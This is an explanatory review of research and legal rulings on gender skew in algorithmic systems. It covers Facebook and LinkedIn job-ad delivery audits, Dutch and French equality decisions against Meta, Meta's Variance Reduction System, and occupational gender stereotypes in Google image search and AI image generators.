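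| Advertisement | Showings to men | Showings to women | Women's share | *Z* for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 49.2% | |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 54.5% | 1.59 |
| Nvidia | 232 | 258 | 52.7% | |
| Netflix | 240 | 272 | 53.1% | 0.15 |
| Leith | 145 | 160 | 52.5% | |
| Reeds | 192 | 166 | 46.4% | −1.56 |

The one significant LinkedIn result, for the sales jobs, barely passed the threshold (*Z* = 2.15). With nine trials, there is a 37% chance of at least one such result even if the platform never skews delivery. The direction of the result is also unclear, because Imana and colleagues call it the opposite of what they expected but describe it as more women seeing the jeweller's advertisement, which is what they had predicted.

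An employer who asks for likely applicants might be partly responsible for a skew, because women and men may differ in how readily they click. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook trials, this time asking Facebook to show the advertisement to as many people as possible. The gaps became smaller, but seven of the nine trials still had a significant skew. Asking for likely applicants seems to have made the skew worse, but it wasn't the only cause.

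### How well the pairs answer the defence

The delivery jobs best answer the defence that the paired jobs require different qualifications. In MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the 2019 study but not on this one, said that someone could argue that selling cars and selling jewellery require different qualifications, but that the differences between delivering pizza and delivering groceries are negligible.

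The software jobs are the most relevant to STEM, but their qualifications are less certain to match. Programming graphics chips may require different skills from working on a streaming service, and more men than women may have the skills for chip programming. But anyone who attributes Facebook's skew to qualifications would still have to explain why it followed the workforce's gender skew in all three pairs, including the one where qualifications hardly differ.

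Interests are harder to rule out as an explanation. The advertisements showed company names and often logos, and Nvidia is well known for its gaming graphics cards. If more men than women follow Nvidia on Facebook, the software could have predicted more clicks from men without having learned anything about who works there. The skew in the advertisement's audience would then resemble the skew in Nvidia's workforce because both relate to the same interests. That would weaken the claim that Facebook's software had learned from past employment, but it wouldn't support the defence that the skew reflects qualifications, since liking a company's products doesn't qualify anyone to work for it.

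### Whether Facebook reflected or amplified the gap

Facebook's skew could reflect, amplify or weaken the gender gap. Suppose women had made up 19% of the audience for the Nvidia advertisement and 35% of the audience for the Netflix one. Those shares would match each company's workforce exactly, and the test would detect a strong skew. If the shares had been 40% and 45%, the test could still detect a skew, although both audiences would have been much more balanced than the workforces. The paired test shows that the platform treated two advertisements differently. Determining whether it reflected, amplified or weakened the gap requires a separate comparison with a baseline.

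Comparing a pair of advertisements can also miss a skew that both share. If women had made up 25% of the Facebook audience for both software jobs, the difference would have been zero. This is a serious limitation for research on STEM, where the main worry is that women see fewer advertisements for software jobs of any kind. Ali and colleagues' comparison of eleven different jobs could detect such a skew, but it didn't control for qualifications.

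Women made up 52.6% of the names the researchers uploaded to LinkedIn for the audience in the table, and they received 52.7% and 53.1% of the showings for the two software jobs. LinkedIn therefore seems to have reflected the audience almost perfectly. Compared with Nvidia's and Netflix's workforces, the same delivery reversed the gap. Only about 12% of the names matched a LinkedIn account, so this comparison could be misleading if women on the list were more or less likely than men to have one.

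Neither study followed viewers to find out whether they applied, so neither shows whether Facebook's delivery helps to reproduce the gap.

### How much skew LinkedIn could have had

The LinkedIn trials were too small to reliably detect a modest skew. The delivery job advertisements in the table each had about 450 usable showings, and at that size a gap had to reach about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. A trial of that size would miss a true gap of 5 points about two times in three.

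LinkedIn also hid the location when two or fewer people in a county saw an advertisement, which removed 31% to 44% of the showings in the table. Imana and colleagues think this didn't distort the results much, because the sex ratio is probably similar across counties.

Errors in inferring viewers' sex are another reason for caution. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) proved in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that, under their assumptions, these errors always make a skew look smaller. For example, if an auditor mislabels 20% of women as men and 20% of men as women, each group contains some of the other, and a true gap of 10 points between two advertisements will appear to be only 6. If there is no true gap, the errors affect both advertisements equally and don't create one.

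The proof applies to any inferred characteristic, but Imana and colleagues tested its practical importance using race, which auditors often guess from surnames and addresses. At a common cut-off, 47% of the North Carolina voters whom this method labelled Black were white. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, an auditor who ignored such errors missed skews in which Black users' chance of seeing an advertisement was between 59% and 85% of white users' (calculated from the published parameters). An auditor who knew everyone's race would have detected these skews. A statistical correction using known error rates also detected them, but the researchers haven't tried it on real advertisements.

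The 2021 LinkedIn trials may have had a similar problem. The researchers gave LinkedIn only first and last names, so a Jennifer Smith on their list could have matched a different Jennifer Smith in one of the "male" counties, whom they would then have counted as a man. Nobody knows how often this happened, but it would have made any skew on LinkedIn harder to find. Facebook reported users' sex, so the researchers didn't need to infer it there.

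The wording also differed, with generic headlines on LinkedIn and phrases from the real job descriptions in Facebook's advertisements for drivers and sales staff. This probably doesn't explain the contrast, because the software jobs had similar results on Facebook with generic headlines. Despite all these problems, the trials would probably have detected a 15-point gap on LinkedIn. They are therefore good evidence that LinkedIn had less skew than Facebook in early 2021, but poor evidence that it had none.

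### Later audits

Both studies describe Facebook as it was before 2023, when Meta extended its correction to ad delivery from housing to job advertisements. Neither of the papers that Imana and colleagues published in 2025 repeated the comparison between paired employers. Their paper on inferred characteristics relied on simulations, and their test of Meta's correction used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

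That test suggests that skew by sex may have become smaller. Even without the correction, women's share of showings was within 5 percentage points of the estimated baseline in 15 of 18 trials. Six of the 18 were for the hair product and golf, which Imana and colleagues had chosen because they expected stereotyped delivery, so at least three of those six were within that range. In 2019, by contrast, the audience for the cosmetics advertisement was more than 90% women. But golf and hair products may be less stereotyped than bodybuilding and cosmetics, and none of the 18 trials used a job advertisement.

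Labelling an advertisement as employment can do little to correct racial skew in its audience. The audience for the hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black with no label, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as employment or credit, and 43–44% when they labelled it as housing.

Other audits suggest that content still affects which sex sees an advertisement. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied political advertising on social media and found that men's share of the audience was on average 6 percentage points higher for populist parties, all else equal. Errors in inferring sex may also affect the Google results. In the small-business campaign, Corpus and Koenecke had to rely on Google's guesses about users' sex, and advertising platforms don't publish how accurate these guesses are. If Google's mistakes were equally common for women and men, the real skew in the click campaign was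 larger than they measured.

Most of the evidence on job advertisements comes from Europe. According to the 2021 study, the research group AlgorithmWatch had replicated Ali and colleagues' findings with European users in 2020. The campaign group Global Witness later advertised real vacancies on Facebook and also found that their delivery differed by sex, as a Dutch lawyer explains in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

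## Dutch and French rulings on Facebook's job advertisements

In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France concluded that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by sex. They were responding to complaints based on tests by the campaign group Global Witness. Researchers outside Meta can show that the delivery is uneven but can't make the company explain why, whereas the equality bodies could at least ask for an explanation.

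### Global Witness's test advertisements

Global Witness became suspicious in 2019 because only 3% of the people who had seen an advertisement for jobs at Facebook itself were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of Facebook's British users. The group then advertised real vacancies in the United Kingdom without asking Facebook to favour either sex, and in 2021 sent the results to the British equality and data protection regulators. It later ran similar advertisements in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and, again, the United Kingdom.

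The table gives women's share of the people who saw each advertisement, calculated from men's share where necessary. The later figures come from the French equality body, from Ekklesia, a British think tank, and from CNN reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

| Job | Where | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | United Kingdom, 2021 | 4% |
| Mechanic | Six countries combined | 9.1% |
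| Pilot | France | 15% |
| Chef | Netherlands | 21% |
| Pilot | United Kingdom, 2021 | 25% |
| Psychologist | India | 39% |
| Psychologist | United Kingdom, 2021 | 77% |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries combined | 78.6% |
| Psychologist | France | 88% |
| Early-childhood post | France | 94% |
| Nursery nurse | United Kingdom, 2021 | 95% |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% |

Of these jobs, mechanic and pilot are the closest to STEM. The higher price of reaching women can't explain the pattern, because several of the advertisements went almost entirely to women. But the jobs need different qualifications, so the tests can't distinguish stereotyping from a real difference in who was qualified. The academic audit tried to do this by comparing paired employers.

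The Indian figure may not be a real exception. If far more men than women use Facebook in India, as they do in Bangladesh, an audience that is 39% women could still have a higher share of women than the pool of people available to Facebook. South African pilot advertisements were a clearer exception, with a split of about 45 to 55.

In 2023, the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, the French Fondation des Femmes and Global Witness filed four complaints with the Dutch and French human rights and data protection authorities.

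### Indirect discrimination, and who has to prove it

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. French law defines indirect discrimination as a provision, criterion or practice that appears neutral but is liable to put some people at a particular disadvantage compared with others. A minimum height for pilots, for example, would exclude more women than men. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary to achieve it.

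A rule that shows each advertisement to the people most likely to click on it is also neutral on its face, but it can still be indirect discrimination if it means that women rarely see advertisements for mechanic jobs. The concept suits software well because it covers proxies. Deleting users' sex from the data would not be a defence if browsing history produced the same audience.

The complainant doesn't have to prove the whole case. It has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that there was none. Statistics can supply those facts, as the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) explains. (The Défenseur des droits is France's independent authority for rights and equality.)

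This rule matters a great deal for advertising because Meta can see the auctions that an advertisement loses, which Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't do for their STEM careers advertisement. Once Global Witness had shown a large enough skew, Meta had to explain it.

### The Dutch opinion

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued Opinion 2025-17 on 18 February 2025. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the complainants had asked whether Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, indirectly discriminated by gender and age when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users.

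According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute found that showing people job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta has to provide it without discriminating. The Institute found that Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect gender discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also held that Meta must monitor how far its algorithm produces stereotyping and take steps to neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown it was doing so.

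Meta acknowledged that a user's gender can be part of the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. According to MediaLaws, the algorithm learns from clicks.

Meta had publicly defended itself by saying that it bars advertisers from targeting job ads by gender, a restriction that covers more than 40 European countries and territories. This doesn't answer the complaint. Global Witness had not targeted either sex, so the skew arose after the advertiser had made its choices.

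Meta has also said that it tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. This is a more serious argument, because irrelevant advertisements help neither job seekers nor employers. But Meta predicts a person's interest partly from what similar people did, so a woman who wants to be a mechanic can miss an advertisement because other women ignored it. Meta would have had to show that advertising jobs this way was necessary, which seems difficult without publishing much more about how its algorithm works.

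### The French decision

The Défenseur des droits reached the same conclusion in decision 2025-182 of 10 October 2025. Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers, had joined the French complaint. The authority's annual report doesn't name the platform, but Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* identifies it as Facebook.

The decision rests on the test results, in particular the early-childhood post shown to an audience that was 94% women and the pilot's post shown to one that was 85% men. It also rests on existing research, which the Défenseur cites as proof that algorithms can automate discrimination. Together these created a presumption of indirect discrimination against both sexes, since each was less likely to see advertisements for jobs held mostly by the other. The Défenseur adds that women may suffer a further loss if the jobs they don't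 see are better paid.

The French authority called the discrimination indirect, although its wording sounds like a description of direct discrimination. In the translation given by HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". Meta had also told the Dutch body that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs, which supports that reading. The label matters in practice because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination, while European law allows very few excuses for direct discrimination.

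### Repeating a stereotype was enough

The Dutch and French bodies both based their findings on a comparison between women and men on Facebook. Neither needed to find that Facebook amplified an existing imbalance by showing an advertisement to an audience more skewed by gender than the occupation itself.

Suppose women are 10% of a country's pilots and half of its Facebook users. If women make up 15% of the people who see an advertisement for pilots, the audience is slightly less male-dominated than the profession. But a man on Facebook is still more than five times as likely as a woman to see the advertisement, which is a disadvantage for women by the Défenseur's reasoning. If the audience were 10% women, it would match the profession exactly, but the legal disadvantage would be greater. Arguing that Facebook only mirrors the labour market is therefore a weak defence in both countries.

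The Dutch opinion found that the algorithm can promote stereotyping if nobody monitors it, and so risks reproducing a gender gap. Global Witness didn't follow the people who saw its advertisements, so it had no evidence that the skew changed who became a mechanic. Neither the Dutch nor the French body required such evidence.

Global Witness said it was concerned that the algorithm was "not just replicating, but exacerbating" society's biases. Its figures can't establish this without data on women's share of each occupation in each country. The claim may be true for some jobs. Women made up 97% of the audience for a Dutch receptionist ad, so their share of the profession could be only slightly higher. But the rulings don't confirm the claim, because the complainants didn't have to prove that Facebook widens the gap.

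The European bodies asked Facebook for something closer to neutrality, measured against its users instead of the workforce, and not for a correction of the labour market. Facebook can show an advertisement to women and men in the same proportions as among its users without anyone agreeing on how many women *should* be mechanics.

### What the rulings can make Meta do

Neither ruling is binding. If the complainants sued, a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, told CNN that the opinion could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change particular algorithms. The Défenseur can make recommendations but can't impose a decision as a court can. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can order it to act by a deadline and, if that fails, publish a special report that names the company.

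The Défenseur gave the platform three months to ensure that its job advertising was not discriminatory. Meta declined to comment on the Dutch opinion. It rejected the French one in November 2025, saying "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." The three months had passed by the time the Défenseur published its annual report in April 2026, but the report's account of the case mentions neither compliance nor an injunction.

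Neither the Dutch nor the French body set a numerical target for the share of women in a job advertisement's audience. The Dutch duty to "neutralise" stereotyping leaves open whether an audience of 40% women, or 25%, would be acceptable for a mechanic's job. Meta's system in the United States has an explicit target, and Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness called it "outrageous" that the company had not applied the same changes everywhere.

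### The American settlement

US civil rights groups had already sued Facebook over targeting, and under earlier settlements it stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. The settlements did not change how Facebook's own system chose which users in the target audience saw an advertisement. Meta acknowledges that, even without such targeting, people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an advertisement, which is the problem the European complaints were about.

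The 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice covered ad delivery, but only for housing. Meta launched its Variance Reduction System in January 2023, and *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that Meta would extend the system to employment and credit later that year. An association of women truck drivers had already filed a complaint against Meta with the federal employment regulator in December 2022. According to Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), the complaint alleges that Meta discriminates against women and older people when it decides who receives job advertisements.

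Someone had to choose a baseline for the system. In Meta's technical paper, Mashayekhi (2023) remarks that even experts have struggled to say what fairness should mean in particular contexts. The settlement uses the *eligible audience*, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Imana and colleagues set out the calculation. The system works out women's share of all the advertisements shown to that audience (*E*) and women's share of the showings of the particular advertisement (*D*), and does the same for men. The variance is

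½ × (|*E*<sub>women</sub> − *D*<sub>women</sub>| + |*E*<sub>men</sub> − *D*<sub>men</sub>|).

With only two groups, the variance is the difference between women's share of all showings in the eligible audience and their share of the advertisement's showings. If women received half of all showings in the eligible audience, an advertisement for mechanics with 9.1% of its showings to women would have a variance of 40.9 percentage points. Women's share of the advertisement's showings would have to rise to at least 40% to bring the variance within 10 points.

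To correct the audience, Meta periodically measures the variance, and a machine-learning program raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. The program receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex, and predicts which change in the bid will bring the audience closer to the baseline. In effect, it relies on proxies for sex, which may also have helped to create the skew it is correcting.

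For housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, the variance by sex must be within 10 points for 91.7% of advertisements and within 5 points for 84.5%. The targets for race are lower, at 81% and 61%.

### How well Meta's system works

The Justice Department released a reviewer's report in December 2023 confirming that Meta had met its targets. But Meta pays the reviewer, a consultancy called Guidehouse, and supplies the totals that Guidehouse checks. Guidehouse runs no advertisements of its own, so it can catch an error in Meta's arithmetic more easily than an error in Meta's data.

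In all 18 trials that Imana and colleagues ran themselves, the correction reduced racial variance from above 10 points to below 10. This result probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. They couldn't see Meta's real baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected advertisements, which almost guarantees that those advertisements appear close to it.

In the researchers' trials, correcting the imbalance led to a smaller audience and a higher price per person. Some of the balance also came from **levelling down**, which means reducing the better-served group's access without improving anyone else's. In all three comparisons by sex for the hair product advertisement, which the researchers expected Facebook to show mostly to women, the correction reduced the number of both men and women who saw it. If the same happened with an advertisement for engineers,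 the audience could become more balanced while fewer women heard about the job.

The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, whether it was shown a thousand times or a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements examined by Imana and colleagues, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. Since the racial target lets 19% of larger housing advertisements miss the 10-point limit, Meta could in principle comply while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers don't claim that Meta does this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small campaigns to rule it out.

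None of these targets applies to jobs, where Meta's correction is voluntary. When Imana and colleagues labelled an advertisement as employment, they found only a weak correction for racial skew. A looser target could explain this, but they couldn't see what target Meta had set.

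## Pictures of occupations in search engines and image generators

Studies of pictures can measure exaggeration directly by comparing women's share of the people pictured as engineers with their share of working engineers in official figures, provided that women's share of current workers is the right baseline. Global Witness's tests of job advertisements lacked such a comparison.

### Google's pictures in 2013

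In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google's image results with US labour statistics. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 pictures for each of 96 occupations, and three people labelled the sex of whoever appeared in each picture. The researchers dropped searches with unclear results ("baker" returned many people with the surname Baker), which left 45 occupations.

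Google's image results showed slightly too few women overall. Kay and colleagues estimated that for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, about 45% of the pictures would show women, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 48%. (Their published odds ratio gives 43.5%.) The pictures also seemed to exaggerate the majority sex's share, but the evidence for this was weaker (*p* = 0.06). The two distortions add up in male-dominated occupations, where Google amplified the gap, and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones.

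Kay and colleagues didn't establish whether the distortion came from Google's ranking or from the web pages it searched. Users may also contribute, since a search engine that learned from their choices could reproduce their preferences. When participants chose a picture for a business presentation about an occupation, they preferred people of the sex that dominates that occupation, even after the researchers controlled for how professional or competent the person looked.

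The pictures also differed in how they showed women and men. Raters found people of an occupation's majority sex more professional and less "inappropriate". Kay and colleagues call this the "sexy construction worker problem", after pictures of women who were plainly not doing the job. The raters' own prejudices could explain part of the difference. *Strike a POSE* (2026) examines a similar problem in four image generators, which tend to show men working and women posing or smiling at the camera, a difference that counting women would not detect.

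### How far pictures change people's estimates

Kay and colleagues also tested whether pictures change what people believe. Participants first estimated women's share of various occupations, and did so quite accurately, with the real shares explaining about 72% of the variation in their answers. Two weeks later they saw eight pictures of an occupation, in which the researchers had set the proportion of women, and estimated again. On average,

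new estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the pictures,

with everything in percentage points. Kay and colleagues describe this as a shift of about 7%, which is easy to misread. Estimates would rise by 7 points only if the pictures changed from all men to all women. A change from 25% to 50% women would raise them by less than 2 points.

The participants gave their second estimate immediately after seeing the pictures, so the effect may have faded afterwards. It may also build up over years of seeing similar pictures, as Kay and colleagues suggest, but their experiment couldn't test that. If the effect does build up, pictures could discourage some women from entering male-dominated fields, since women tend to prefer fields with more women. A shift of 2 points seems too small to have much influence by itself.

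### Pictures, text and the census

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 349,500 Google images in August 2020 for 3,495 social categories, including occupations and roles such as "neighbour", and scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

Across the 685 occupations with matching official US figures, the average was 0.08 among real workers and 0.15 in the pictures. This means that women were 46% of workers and 42.5% of the people in the pictures, counting each occupation equally. The 3.5-percentage-point difference is statistically clear but small, and close to what Kay and colleagues found seven years earlier.

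Guilbeault and colleagues also compared pictures with text. They used word embeddings, which represent each word by the words that appear near it, to measure whether a category appeared more often near words like "she" or words like "he" in Google News. Across 2,986 categories, the average lean towards men was 0.03 in text and 0.14 in pictures. These numbers aren't in quite the same units, because the text scale runs from the most female category to the most male one and doesn't measure the share of women or men. The result held under other ways of scaling the text. A simple explanation is that a sentence about a doctor needn't mention the doctor's sex, while a photograph usually shows it.

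The experiment had 423 American participants. Those in two of the groups each used Google to look up 22 of 54 occupations in science, technology and the arts. One group uploaded a picture of each occupation, and the other uploaded a written description from Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated which sex they associated with each occupation.

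The picture group's associations were 0.06 stronger than those of the other two groups, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 the strongest possible. The text and control groups didn't differ. For some occupations, the difference between groups was far larger than average. "Model", for example, scored −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

These results show that looking for pictures strengthened people's associations, but not that it made them less accurate. If 90% of the people in an occupation are men, a stronger association with men may be closer to the truth. The participants also chose which pictures to upload, so the effect reflects their choices as well as Google's results.

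Afterwards, participants took a test that measured how much faster they paired men with science and women with the arts than the reverse. The picture group showed more of this bias than the control group, both immediately after the searches and three days later. But immediately after the searches, the picture group was not significantly more biased than the text group. Guilbeault and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, partly because researchers dispute how reliable such tests are.

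### Younger women and older men

Pictures can also distort the age of women in an occupation. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men on every platform. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, women were 6.5 years younger than men on the film site IMDb and 5.4 years younger in Google's images.

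In the US workforce there is no systematic age difference between women and men. Google's pictures therefore didn't just exaggerate a real gap, and in some industries they reversed one. Women in production and service work were older than men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues checked, but in the pictures the men were older. (They compared whole industries because the census doesn't give ages by sex for each occupation.)

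In another experiment, with 459 participants, people who uploaded a picture of a woman in an occupation estimated the average age in that occupation to be 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and people who uploaded a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher. These figures imply a difference of 2.39 years between the two groups of uploaders, but the paper also reports that difference as 5.46 years, so the size of the effect is unclear.

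The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who think of an occupation as young may be more likely to pick a picture of a woman. The effect is smaller after accounting for existing beliefs. In the control group, participants who thought of an occupation as mostly female estimated its workers to be 2.15 years younger, and uploading pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years.

Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in writing by ChatGPT. In June 2024 they asked one of its models, GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names. They had matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. Compared with the men, the women in these CVs were on average

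- 1.6 years younger,
- 1.3 years more recently graduated, and
- 0.9 years less experienced.

The model seems to have introduced the age gap, since the workforce has none. The gap in experience is harder to judge, because real women may have somewhat less experience than men of the same age, given their more frequent career breaks. A jobseeker would presumably replace the invented dates with her own, but an employer who used such CVs as examples or to test software would be using CVs in which women have less experience than men.

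The model also scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Scores increased with age, and they rose 0.04 points more per year of age for men than for women, a difference of only 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men, so neither sex had the advantage at every age.

### Do image generators exaggerate their training data?

An image generator learns from captioned pictures and draws new ones to match a user's request, called a prompt. Early audits found that these programs underrepresented women relative to the workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and by Luccioni and colleagues, who found that men dominated the pictures across 150 occupations.

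A generator's pictures can be compared with the workforce or with the pictures it learned from. A generator could copy its training data perfectly and still show too few women, if the data had too few. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines whether generators amplify the bias in their training data. The paper studies Stable Diffusion because that model's training data were public.

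For each of 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. They then generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If *T* is women's percentage of the training pictures and *G* their percentage of the generated ones, the amplification is

|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|.

A positive result means the generated pictures are further from an even split. The average was 12.6 percentage points, which looks like strong evidence that the generator exaggerates the imbalance.

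But the test prompts never mention a person's sex, whereas captions often do, especially when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that indicated the mechanic's sex, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. The prompts therefore draw mainly on what the generator learned from captions that don't mention sex, and those captions accompany fewer pictures of women.

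Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the problem with percentages that fit a set of 1,000 pictures of engineers, half of which have captions that mention the engineer's sex.

| Caption | Pictures | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions sex ("a female engineer") | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Doesn't ("an engineer") | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

Women might appear in 25% of a generator's 1,000 training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of the 500 whose captions resemble the prompt "an engineer". A generator that had learned this pattern perfectly would draw women 10% of the time when given that prompt. If amplification is measured as how much further the generated pictures are from 50% women than the training pictures are, it is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points compared with all 1,000 pictures, and zero compared with the 500.

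Seshadri and colleagues measured how much of the amplification disappeared as they made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

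The mismatch therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent amplification, and perhaps more. The last row understates the generator's amplification, because many of those captions specify the person's sex and the generator nearly always produces a picture that matches. For captions that don't specify it, amplification was 2.05 points. The averages also exclude cases in which the generated pictures favoured the opposite sex from the training pictures, so they can't show how often the generator reversed a gap.

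### Programmers are an exception

The averages don't show what happened in the mathematics-heavy fields. The table combines Seshadri and colleagues' figures for one version of Stable Diffusion with the US employment figures that Gupta and Brown use.

| Occupation | Women among US workers, 2023 | Women in training pictures | Women in generated pictures, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 16% | 21% | 0–3% |
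| Programmer | 22% | 23% | 0–0.2% |
| Scientist | 48% | 33% | 23–29% |
| Surgeon | 22% | 30% | 16–83% |
| Nurse | 87% | 89% | 100% |

Women made up about the same share of programmers in the training pictures as in the workforce, but at most 0.2% of the generated programmers. The mismatch between captions and prompts probably can't explain all of this gap. If captions mentioned programmers' sex as often as mechanics', women would be about 12% of the programmers whose captions left it out (7.4 of every 61.3). Either captions mention women's and men's sex far more unevenly for programmers than for mechanics, or the generator exaggerated women's underrepresentation.

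Women already made up a smaller share of scientists in the training pictures than in the workforce. The workforce figure is a rough baseline, though, because the official category includes psychologists and social scientists as well as physicists.

The results for surgeons depend heavily on the prompt. "A portrait photo of a surgeon" produced 16% women, and "a photo of a surgeon at work" produced 83%. An audit using only one of these prompts could therefore find either that the program amplifies the gap or that it reverses it, depending on which prompt was used.

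Developers need to know whether an image generator exaggerated its training data or copied the wrong part of them, because the cause affects whether a fix such as rewriting captions might work. The result is the same either way for a student who asks for a picture of a programmer and always gets a man.

### Generators in 2025 and 2026

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial generators in July and August 2025. Each received 75 prompts that didn't mention sex, divided equally among stereotypically male, stereotypically female and neutral professions. The table gives women's share, calculated from the published figures for men.

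| | Male-typed professions | Neutral professions | Female-typed professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers | 19% | 50% | 83% |
| All 13 generators | 7% | 32% | 78% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 4% | 56% | 84% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 4% | 60% | 96% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 36% | 56% | 63% |

On average, the generators amplified the gender gap in male-typed professions and drew mostly men in neutral ones. In female-typed professions, they drew a slightly higher share of men than actually work there, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Contreras describes this result as too few men, which contradicts the averages. As in Google's results in 2013, men were overrepresented overall, and this did the most harm in fields where they were already the majority.

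Gen-4 produced the most stereotyped pictures of the 13 generators, even though its gender split was nearly even overall, at 47% men. It drew almost only men in male-typed professions and almost only women in female-typed ones. Nova Canvas instead weakened the gap in both kinds of profession. The samples are small, since 4% is one picture out of 25. Contreras also works for the company that makes the testing tool.

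One possible reason for amplification is that a generator tends to draw the most typical person for each prompt. If it always drew the majority sex, an occupation with 60% men would be shown as 100% men. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the generator Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt named only the occupation. Official figures existed for eight of those 11, and seven of the eight had a higher share of women than the overall workforce.

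Newer versions of Stable Diffusion haven't steadily reduced the share of men in their pictures. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four versions, and the share of men was 77% in the two oldest, 81% in the next and 70% in the newest. Programmers were at least 97% men in every version, and engineers at least 96%.

Gupta and Brown's figures for other occupations look less reliable. They report that teachers were mostly men in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Seshadri and colleagues found 58% to 87% women in the same version. The prompts differed slightly, but Gupta and Brown's software may also have misclassified many women as men, and they checked only 50 pictures by hand. Both studies found almost no women among programmers and engineers.

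### Generators that show more women than the workforce

Some image generators now reverse the gender gap. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that women make up about 30% of scientists but appeared in 76% of the pictures that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew for "a scientist". *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* found something similar for American critical-care doctors, and *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* found that Google's Imagen reversed the gap among hospital finance chiefs.

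| Occupation | Women among real workers | Women in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | about 30% | DALL-E 3 76%, Emu 32%, Stable Diffusion XL 4%, Stable Cascade 0% |
| Critical-care doctor (adults) | 27% | DALL-E 3 78%, Stable Diffusion 3.0 20%, Midjourney 6.0 9% |
| Hospital finance chief | 35% | Imagen 58%, Midjourney 16%, DALL-E 0% |

Meta's image generator, Emu, reflects the gender gap among scientists almost exactly if women are 30% of scientists, but amplifies it if they are 48%, as in Gupta and Brown's figures.

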